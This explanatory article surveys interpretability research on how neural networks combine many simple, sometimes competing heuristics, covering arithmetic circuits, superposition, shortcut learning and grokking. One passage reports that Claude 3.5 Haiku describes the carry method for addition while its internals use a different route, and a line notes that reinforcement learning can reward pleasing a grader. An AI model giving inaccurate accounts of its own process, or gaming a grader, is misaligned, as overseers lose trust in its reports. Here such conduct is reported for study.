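# Conflicting heuristics inside neural networks, and how interpretability finds and repairs them

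## How a neural network adds many contributions into one answer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Its developers choose the form of the function and a training procedure, which adjusts the parameters, example by example, to improve the network's outputs. Nobody specifies how the trained network reaches its answers. Interpretability research tries to work this out after training, and its mechanistic branch does so by examining and altering the network's internal computation.

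Researchers who look inside a neural network often find that it uses many heuristics for a task rather than one procedure. These heuristics are simple learned rules, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and pushes the output towards certain answers. Some duplicate each other's work, and some push in opposite directions. Fragmentation is the general term for a network's use of several separate mechanisms or representations where one would suffice. (A mechanism is the internal computation by which a network produces a behaviour.) This raises the question of how fragmented the computation is. It also raises the question of whether a model that behaves as though it were pursuing a goal has one representation of that goal, in one place and one form, or several that may disagree.

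### From prompt to next word

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current AI assistants. A transformer language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, a running sum that every layer reads and adds to.

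Each layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word of a prompt takes a weighted average over the words so far, transforms it and adds the result to the last word's vector. The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the residual stream, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. Heads, neurons and whole MLP layers are called components, meaning the parts of a network that a researcher can intervene on.

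Nothing in this design overwrites the residual stream; layers only add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made that observation the basis of their method. The final vector is then a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out in a form equivalent to

h_final = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

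Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, L is the number of layers, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the vectors that layer k adds. Each attention term is the sum of one vector per head. A component can delete information by adding the negative of what an earlier component wrote. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons do this.

At the last position the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a logit, a score that the softmax function then turns into a probability by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, and every component has its own share of it. Researchers call that share the component's direct logit attribution. (A rescaling step just before the multiplication complicates matters slightly. The usual practice is to treat its factor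 as a constant for any given prompt.)

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model completes the prompt "The Louvre is in the city of" with either "Paris" or "Rome", and only three components affect the answer. A landmark head retrieves the location of the named building and adds 2 to the logit for "Paris". An art neuron, active on any prompt about famous art, adds 3 to "Rome". A suppressor head, active when the prompt names something French, subtracts 2 from "Rome". The contributions sum to 2 for "Paris" and 1 for "Rome", so the model gives "Paris" a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73%.

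If we ablate the suppressor head, we remove its contribution to see what changes. Rome's score rises to 3, and Rome wins by the same margin, with the same 73%.

| Components left running | "Paris" | "Rome" | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Landmark head and art neuron | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Landmark head and suppressor head | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Art neuron and suppressor head | 0 | 1 | −1 |

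The landmark head and the art neuron are in competition because they support different answers to the same input. Redundancy is fragmentation in which several mechanisms support the same answer. If the model had a duplicate landmark head, for example, Paris would lead by 4 to 1, and it would still lead by 2 to 1 if either copy were removed.

The mechanisms that shape the answer can also change from one prompt to the next (context-dependent switching). If the question is about the Trevi Fountain instead, the suppressor head is inactive, the landmark head adds 2 to Rome, and the art neuron adds its usual 3, so Rome wins by 5 to 0. The landmark head and the art neuron, which competed over the Louvre, now support the same answer. Redundancy and competition therefore describe how components relate on a particular input, and neither is a fixed property of a component.

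None of this is necessarily a fault, and the invented model gets both landmarks right. "Art means Rome" is a crude rule, but with an exception for French things it may work for nearly every prompt the model receives, and a duplicate head protects the answer if one copy misfires. However, the model gets the Prado wrong. The landmark head adds 2 to Madrid, and the art neuron adds 3 to Rome. Nothing French is present to activate the suppressor head, so the model answers Rome instead of Madrid. The art neuron is a shortcut, a heuristic that works on the training data but fails on other inputs where the task's real rule still holds.

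Real models assemble some answers in roughly this way. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) applied direct logit attribution to the open model Pythia-2.8b on prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read from the subject and raise the scores of answers associated with the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Others read from "country of" and raise the scores of countries in general, largely regardless of which landmark the prompt names. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers also raise many answers of the requested type. Most of these mechanisms cannot do the task alone, but Italy gets the highest total score because it is both associated with the Colosseum and a country.

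The subject heads also misfire. When a prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still pushes towards "basketball", but the model can answer correctly as long as enough other components push towards countries. Chughtai and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand and kept only those where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Their result therefore describes how successful recall works, but not how often a misfire leads to a wrong answer.

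### Testing what a component does

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the output. Components also read the output of earlier ones, so a head that adds nothing directly to any logit may still supply information that a later head uses. Researchers have to intervene on the network to detect these indirect effects.

Ablation, the simplest intervention, replaces a component's output with another value, such as zero or the component's average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that zero has no special meaning for most components, and considers using the average, called mean ablation, slightly more principled. The choice can change the result. If the suppressor head subtracts 1 from Rome's score on an average prompt, mean ablation leaves the two cities tied at 2, whereas zero ablation gave Rome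 a clear win.

Activation patching, a more targeted method, replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one component's activation with the saved one, and measures how much the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Both prompts are in English and ask for a landmark's location, so patching a component that deals only with those facts makes no difference. If patching a component does shift the logits, that component has to do with which landmark it is. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest.

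The result depends on which run supplies the activations. Noising copies activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see what is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to see what is sufficient to restore it. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. Noising one changes nothing because the other still works, so an experimenter who stops there will conclude that neither matters. Denoising finds both. The most natural experiment, knocking out one part at a time, is therefore poorly suited to detecting redundancy. If the behaviour instead needs both components together, noising finds them but denoising misses them.

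Whether we can detect competition between components depends on what we measure. The suppressor head doesn't change the logit for "Paris", so tracking that logit alone would miss it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, here Paris minus Rome, partly because it can detect components that work against the correct answer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that measuring probability may fail to reveal such components.

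With these tools researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a small subset of components and connections that accounts for a network's behaviour on a task, and the standard test is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score the result, called faithfulness, as

F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

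C is the circuit, M is the full model, ∅ is the model with everything ablated, and m is a measure, such as the logit difference, averaged over the task's prompts. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated one. Applying the same formula to everything outside the circuit checks completeness, and the ideal score is then 0 because the circuit should already include everything that matters.

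F can exceed 1, so it should not be read as a percentage explained. In the Louvre example with zero ablation, m(∅) is 0 and m(M) is 1, so the last column of the table is also the faithfulness of whichever components are left running. The landmark and suppressor heads together score 4, compared with 1 for the full model, because this circuit leaves out the competitor. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one of its circuits. One possible reason is that the circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer, but the score alone is not enough to confirm this.

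The benchmark *MIB* (2025) computes two scores over a range of circuit sizes. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher for circuits that perform well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which counts faithfulness above 1 as error and is therefore more useful for studying competition. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

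### Features, superposition and the choice of unit

Heads and neurons are parts of a network's design, and its computation may not divide along the same lines. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that it does not, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to a recognisable property or concept and may involve many neurons.

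One explanation for the mixed-up neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced it deliberately by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active together, which limits the resulting error, and the network's nonlinear step filters out much of the remaining noise.

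Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons. If these models do use superposition, some of the small opposing contributions that researchers measure may be interference between concepts that share neurons, rather than the effects of a competing rule.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

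x = f_1·v_1 + f_2·v_2 + … + b + ε

The v's are the feature directions, the f's are their strengths on this input, b is a constant and ε is what the dictionary doesn't capture. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, which keeps nearly all of them at zero. The dictionaries that Marks and colleagues trained had 64 features per dimension of x, but the error term still accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

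How fragmented a computation looks depends heavily on the units used to describe it. Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M, a very small model, handles subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Fewer than 100 nodes (features and error terms) explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half.

Later work weakened this seemingly strong evidence that neurons were the wrong unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to the task with Llama 3.1 8B. They measured neurons before the MLP's output matrix mixes them together, whereas earlier work had measured them afterward, and this made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for scoring each neuron's importance, roughly 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness. The two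 models differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred, so the counts are not directly comparable. Still, much of the neuron circuits' apparent size evidently came from how they were measured, and the number of parts alone is weak evidence of fragmentation.

Attribution graphs apply these ideas to a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a substitute model that replaces the MLP neurons with sparse features. They then draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the leftover errors and the output logits, and whose edges show how much each node directly adds to another. After pruning weak connections, they test the remaining graph by changing features in the original model. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph had two main paths, one from the word "sport" to sports in general and one from the name to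 basketball. Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other path. Anthropic made the method available to outside researchers in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), noting that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. Without a correction for its errors, the best substitute for an 18-layer test model matched the original's top token on only half of the test prompts. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain why a head drew on one word rather than another. By default, the graphs show only active features, so they omit any mechanism that another one completely suppressed.

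## How simple rules combine to solve arithmetic and other tasks

Arithmetic is a hard test for the idea that networks run on heuristics, because exact procedures exist and a rule such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" can't determine the exact answer by itself. A language model that subtracts correctly might have learned an exact procedure, or it might have memorised a great many answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for both and reported something in between, which they called a bag of heuristics.

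### Following "226 − 68 =" through a model

The researchers studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older and weaker Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had special training in arithmetic. Every prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. The answer was always a single token, so the model had to produce "158" all at once rather than digit by digit. To find the mechanism, the researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly. The details below are for Llama3-8B, and the other three models gave similar results.

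The researchers began with activation patching. On "226 − 68 =", they patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38:

E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is a probability before the patch and P\* is the same probability after it. A component with a high average E over many prompts matters to the calculation.

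Few attention heads were needed for arithmetic. Six were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed twenty. The first MLP layer adds numerical information at each operand, for instance that a number is above 100 or ends in 8. One head then copies information from the first operand to the equals sign, another copies from the operator and another from the second operand. MLP layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. Probes, simple classifiers trained to read the answer from the model's activations, succeeded only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

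This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Faithfulness is based on the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit, not on the share of problems the circuit got right. For example, if that ratio is 0.5 with everything ablated and 0.98 with only the circuit running, faithfulness is (0.98 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.96, even though another token still has the largest logit.

The researchers then examined individual neurons. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to it, so they treated each of the four operators as having its own circuit.

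Many of these neurons respond to patterns that a person can recognise. One in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and the vector it writes raises the logits of numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic. An indirect heuristic responds to one operand and often supplies information to later layers instead of promoting answers. A neuron in layer 16 is active on additions when an operand is 100 or less, but the numbers it promotes most, such as 922, 169 and 322, have no obvious connection to the sum.

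| Type of rule | Example of what the neuron responds to |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | An operand has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same, so a subtraction gives 0 |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

An invented example shows how rules that each match many numbers could together produce an exact answer. Suppose that each of four rules adds 1 to the logit of every number it matches. The rules match numbers from 150 to 180, even numbers, numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 5, and numbers with 5 in the tens place. Then 158 gets 4 added to its logit, and no other number gets more than 3.

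The researchers labeled each neuron by comparing the prompts that a rule covers with an equal number of prompts that activated the neuron most. For direct heuristics, they also considered how strongly the neuron promoted the right answer. A neuron got a rule's label if at least 60% of the prompts matched, and it could have several labels. By this test, 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one heuristic.

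### Removing the rules, and where they came from

A label could describe when a neuron is active without describing what it contributes to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues therefore ablated all the neurons with a given label and tested the model on 100 prompts that the rule covered and 100 that it did not. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than on the others. The model still answered most of the covered prompts correctly because several unrelated rules support each answer, and because some neurons are inactive on prompts that their rule should cover, so ablating them has no effect there. The invented set of rules above lacks this redundancy, so without the tens-digit rule, 158 ties with 168 and 178.

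For each prompt, a second experiment ablated the neurons whose rules applied to the operands and result. This impaired performance far more than ablating the same number of neurons labeled with irrelevant rules. It is better evidence than the first experiment that the model uses a bag of heuristics, because it removes several heuristics that support the same answer at once.

Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. The researchers considered whether its errors occur because too few rules apply to some prompts or because the rules that apply promote the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the prompts it got wrong, which is evidence against a shortage of rules. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly higher on the prompts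 it answered correctly, so the paper attributes the errors mainly to weak promotion. Both the samples and the difference in contribution are small. The comparison leaves out how strongly the same neurons promoted the wrong answer, so competition between rules may explain some of the errors.

To see how the heuristics developed, the researchers examined published training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The neurons that implement heuristics in the final model took on their roles gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept those roles to the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution to performance. Ablating 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

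That history comes from Pythia-6.9B, which is bad at arithmetic. After training, it gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because half of the valid division prompts have the answer 0. A model that learns subtraction properly might have a different history, and small networks trained only on modular addition can learn a compact algorithm.

### Two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

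In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, computes a sum. To see what each addition feature responds to, they plotted its activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths favour 95. The intermediate features work like entries in a lookup table, and the model has in effect memorised the single-digit addition table.

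The graph has no separate step for carrying the 1, and the method doesn't need one. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to pick 95 over 85 or 105. If the approximate path were always that accurate, these two crude paths would add every pair of numbers correctly.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But the graph for the 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing the sums. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses an algorithm.

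The lookup features also activate when a sum is only implied. The one for 6 + 9 is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes begins at minute 6, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year of publication, 1995, and when Lindsey and colleagues substituted the feature for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards "9" as the answer, but because the multiplication is still to come, they also feed later features that lead to 27. The lookup features therefore look more like a subroutine than a rule of thumb for one kind of prompt. However, these examples were chosen from the successes, and the researchers say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

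Llama models also reuse arithmetic neurons across problem formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) posed the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a core set of neurons that the models use for all three. When Llama-3-8B solved an addition or subtraction problem as code or as a word problem but failed on the symbolic version, copying those neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures. They concluded that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the state of that circuit. But these neurons are in late layers and help write the answer, so the copied activations may already have contained it.

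### From Othello to centimetres

The 2024 post *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* argued that OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, also finds those moves with many separate rules. Earlier work had found that the network represents the state of the board. The two findings are compatible, since a network can use many separate rules to compute its model of the board. Nikankin and colleagues, who cite the post as concurrent work, thought arithmetic was the more surprising case. They argued that rules could cover a board game completely, but that no heuristic is likely to work for every sum.

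Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, approached the question from the task instead of the neurons. They asked models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on the sign of a margin,

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

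where r₁ and r₂ are the numerals and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units. Here the numerals contribute about +1.96 and the units −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is larger, but only just. In their definition, a cue is a heuristic if a rule that uses it alone gets some comparison wrong. "Pick the larger numeral" is a heuristic and so is "pick the larger unit", whatever goes on inside the model. The full margin isn't one, because it is always right.

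All the models became less accurate as the margin approached zero. The researchers then tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer over the other. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, the exact margin explained 69% of the variance over all examples but only 2% among near-ties. Two yes-or-no cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% over all examples and 76% among near-ties. A model that relied on those cues alone would make systematic errors. For example, it could not distinguish 110 cm against 1.2 m from 130 cm against 1.2 m, because the left-hand numeral and the right-hand unit are larger in both.

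The study also found directions in the models' activation space that corresponded to the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. Swapping these between examples steered the answer better than swapping each quantity's total size. This result is little help in judging whether the comparison is crude, because the expected answer in the test was the sign of the two differences added together, and their sum is the exact margin. A model could compare numerals and units separately, add the results and be right every time. The evidence for crude rules comes mainly from the yes-or-no cues, and that evidence is incomplete. When the researchers allowed a nonlinear transformation of each cue, the exact margin became the best predictor over all examples, though it still did badly on near-ties.

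Sasaki and colleagues cannot rule out exact computation, which they say may coexist with heuristics in one model. A reasoning version of Qwen3, which writes out its steps, often converted the units explicitly.

### When a set of rules amounts to an algorithm

A network that contains many separate rules could still be using an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues looked for rules based on remainders, including the remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13. By the Chinese remainder theorem, those three remainders together uniquely identify every whole number from 0 to 1,000, and engineers have built computer arithmetic on this principle. A set of such rules that always worked correctly would therefore be an exact method.

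We usually want an algorithm to be a short procedure that keeps working as the numbers get longer, as column subtraction does. Getting every case right is not enough. A table with 90,601 entries would cover every addition of two numbers from 0 to 300, but most people would call that memorisation. Prompts limited to single-token numbers cannot test whether a model's method works on longer ones. The evidence against an algorithm in Llama3-8B is only that its rules have gaps and that it makes mistakes a sound procedure would not make.

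A neuron that is active when the result of a subtraction falls between 150 and 180, as it does for 226 − 68, already depends on the difference between the two numbers. The label "range heuristic" describes when the neuron is active, but not how the network got information about that difference. Some of the subtraction may happen as the network combines its representations of the operands, and this process could be quite systematic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) offer a rival account in which language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm.

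People also wrote the list of rules, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The list is long, with 83 remainder classes for a single number. Some of their important neurons had patterns that matched nothing on it. Naganna and colleagues applied the same labels to neurons that all three of their formats shared. In Llama-3-8B, an average of only 30.6% of these neurons got exactly the same set of labels in every format, although partial agreement was well above chance. The causal tests show that these neurons matter, but it is much less clear how to describe them.

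Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, describe a more orderly structure than a bag of heuristics. In the Llama 3 models and Olmo 2 7B, they found groups of neurons that separately affect the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. They ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 while replacing the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the last digit, the answer should become 573. In additions by Llama3-8B, such swaps produced the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The groups covered about 60% of MLP neurons per layer on average, and the main experiments avoided sums with carries. In a separate test, swapping in units activations from a sum that carried a 1 usually left the tens digit unchanged, so something outside these groups probably handles carrying.

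On this view, some heuristics are fragments of digit-by-digit arithmetic. A neuron for "remainder 4 when divided by 5" responds to results ending in 4 or 9, so it may be a units-digit neuron, and a neuron for 200 to 290 may be tracking the hundreds digit. Baeumel and colleagues support this with a small exploratory analysis of individual neurons. But digit-by-digit arithmetic can't explain every heuristic, because Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron for divisibility by 8, which depends on the last three digits together.

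### What single-digit tokens might change

All four models in the original study pack several digits into one token. Nikankin and colleagues note that human methods depend on separating the digits, so a model that writes one digit at a time might work differently. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, tested part of this by training small transformers on three-digit addition and varying the tokens in the question and the answer independently. When the answer was one token, a probe at the equals sign could read all three digits by the last layer. When the answer was three tokens, the probe could read only the next digit, and its accuracy on the others stayed near chance. Splitting the question differently did not change this pattern. Models that answer in single digits therefore have a different task, which they can solve in steps.

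These small models wrote the units first, so they never had to predict a carry, but ordinary text puts the hundreds first. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) probed two larger models with single-digit tokens, Gemma and Mistral, as they produced the first digit of an answer. The second digit could be partly decoded, but the third hardly at all, which suggests that the models check only one digit ahead for a carry. That method would fail on a sum such as 347 + 256, where the tens add up to 9, so the units determine whether the answer starts with 5 or 6. Single-digit tokens make it possible for a model to add step by step, but it can still use a heuristic to choose the first digit.

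### Whether heuristics are all there is

Some people take the idea much further and hypothesise that everything a neural network computes consists of simple local functions learned from data, and that networks generalise by combining these functions in ways that did not occur in training. If this is right, planning and search are also made of heuristics, and larger models are more capable mostly because they have more heuristics and combine them better.

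The hypothesis seems to rule nothing out, because any computation breaks down into simple functions if there is no limit on their number. Even a program that follows an exact algorithm runs on logic gates. Supporters accept much of this and mainly defend a claim that could turn out false, that people will be able to understand the pieces and how they fit together. But someone can understand every logic gate in a processor and still have no idea what the processor is doing. The hypothesis would rule out more if it limited, for example, how many other rules each rule can draw on or how much information passes between them.

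The evidence is also probably skewed toward simple rules, because current methods find them more easily than computations spread over many components. We should therefore expect the list of discovered heuristics to grow whether or not the strong hypothesis is true.

Critics also point to how GPT-4 decodes shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It does best on a shift of 13, by far the most common in text, which fits a store of memorised rules. But it also does better on short shifts than on long ones, and much better on a shift of 1 than the rarity of that cipher would suggest. To the critics, this looks like step-by-step reasoning in which errors accumulate. Supporters reply that a heuristic for moving one letter along, which the model can chain only a few times, would give the same results. But a short rule applied repeatedly is close to what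 most people mean by an algorithm, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as one. The supporters' account does give researchers something specific to look for inside the model, namely components that turn *a* into *b* and *b* into *c*, and others that chain those steps together.

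## Why training leaves shortcuts and rival solutions in place

Training does little to remove or merge the heuristics a network has learned. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which runs the network on some training examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then moves every weight, or adjustable parameter, a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training reinforces anything that lowers the loss on the training data, including rules that a person would consider cheating. If three mechanisms already produce the right answer, nothing in the loss pushes the network to merge them into one.

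### Why shortcuts come first and then stay

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) collects many cases of networks that learned shortcuts. A common illustration is a classifier that separates cows from camels by the colour of the ground.

Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of the training photos, with grass for cows and sand for camels. The animal's shape always identifies it but is much harder to extract. A very simple learner adds up two votes, one from the background and one from the shape, and converts the total into a probability p for the correct animal. With the standard loss, −log p, each photo pushes on the weights in proportion to 1 − p. At the start p is 0.5 everywhere, so the average push towards the shape rule is 0.5. If the learner picks up the background rule first and gets as far as it can with that alone, p becomes 0.95 on the matching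 photos and 0.05 on the rest. The average push towards the shape rule is now

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

The training signal for the better rule is now less than a fifth of what it was, because the shortcut has already removed most of the error. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. If every cow in the training data stood on grass and every camel on sand, the signal would shrink towards zero, and no training photo would show that the two rules differ.

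Suppose the network eventually learns the shape rule, which adds 6 to the correct animal's lead over the other, while the background adds or subtracts 2. On a mismatched photo, the correct animal leads by 4, so the network gives it a probability of 98%. Such photos still lower the weight on the background, but only about a thousandth as strongly as training first raised it. The shortcut can therefore remain long after a better rule dominates, and it can still decide the answer when the better rule responds weakly, such as to a half-hidden cow on a beach. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness because pleasing the grader can earn as much reward as doing the task.

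### Grokking, or how a general rule displaces a memorised one

Sometimes training does replace a poor solution with a good one. The best-studied case is modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Power and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of the table for such operations. The networks soon got every training problem right but nearly every other problem wrong. Much later, they learned to solve the rest. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

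Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) reran a standard version in *Are UFOs Real?*, using division modulo 97, which is closely related to modular addition. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and got 99% of that half right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then climbed to 99% by about step 79,000.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned when it grokked addition modulo 113. The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It uses several circles at once, and on circle k consecutive numbers are k places apart. In simplified form, the logit for a candidate answer c to the sum a + b modulo p is

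logit(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each cosine equals 1 when c is correct. On the 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Circle 1 gives 2 a score of 1, but it gives the wrong answer 3 a score only slightly lower, 0.87. Circle 5 also gives 2 a score of 1, but it gives 3 a score of −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a total of 2 and the wrong answer a total of 0.

This circuit formed gradually. In roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000, the clock circuit grew while performance on new sums remained poor. This growth was visible because deleting the circuit's frequencies from the logits increasingly hurt performance on the training sums, although the intact network's accuracy there hardly changed. The memorising circuit then faded, and accuracy on new sums jumped. For a while, the two circuits were redundant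 on the training sums but competed on new ones, where memorised answers only added noise.

The memorising circuit fades even though it already gets the training sums right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They call a circuit more efficient if it produces larger logits from smaller weights. In their explanation of grokking, the general circuit is slower to learn than the memorising one but more efficient, so weight decay favours it.

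A simplified calculation shows why the less efficient circuit disappears. Let a circuit's logit be s·u·v, where u and v are weights in two successive layers and s is a constant. The cheapest way to get a logit of z is to make u and v equal, and the sum of their squares is then

u² + v² = 2z/s

The weight penalty per unit of logit is therefore 2/s. If two circuits support the same answer, shifting a unit of logit from the circuit with the higher penalty to the one with the lower penalty leaves the output unchanged and reduces the total size of the weights. Weight decay favours this shift until the circuit with the higher penalty is gone.

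Now let the memorising circuit use a separate pair of weights for each of D training examples. Its total cost is 2Dz/s_mem, which grows with the dataset. The general circuit uses the same weights for every example, so it costs 2z/s_gen however many there are. The two costs are equal at a critical dataset size of

D_crit = s_mem / s_gen

For example, if weight decay penalises the general circuit as much as 3,000 memorised answers, it favours memorising when there are fewer than 3,000 training examples and the general circuit when there are more. Real memorising circuits share some weights between examples, so their penalty may not grow in proportion to the number of examples.

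The theory predicts that a critical dataset size exists, but researchers have to find its value by experiment. Varma and colleagues tested the prediction by taking networks that had already grokked modular addition and training them further on fewer examples. When the new dataset was small enough, the networks lost the general rule and went back to memorising, which the researchers call ungrokking. Stronger weight decay did not noticeably change the critical size, as expected if that size depends only on the relative efficiency of the circuits. Near the critical size, some networks showed semi-grokking, a late improvement that stopped at partial accuracy. Ungrokking is especially good evidence for the theory because, if networks simply discovered the rule after enough training, there would be no reason for them to lose it again.

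Weight decay can't be the only thing that favours the general rule, though. When Sheppard and colleagues trained without it, all eight of their networks still grokked, but they took a median of 1.255 million steps, compared with 98,000 with weight decay.

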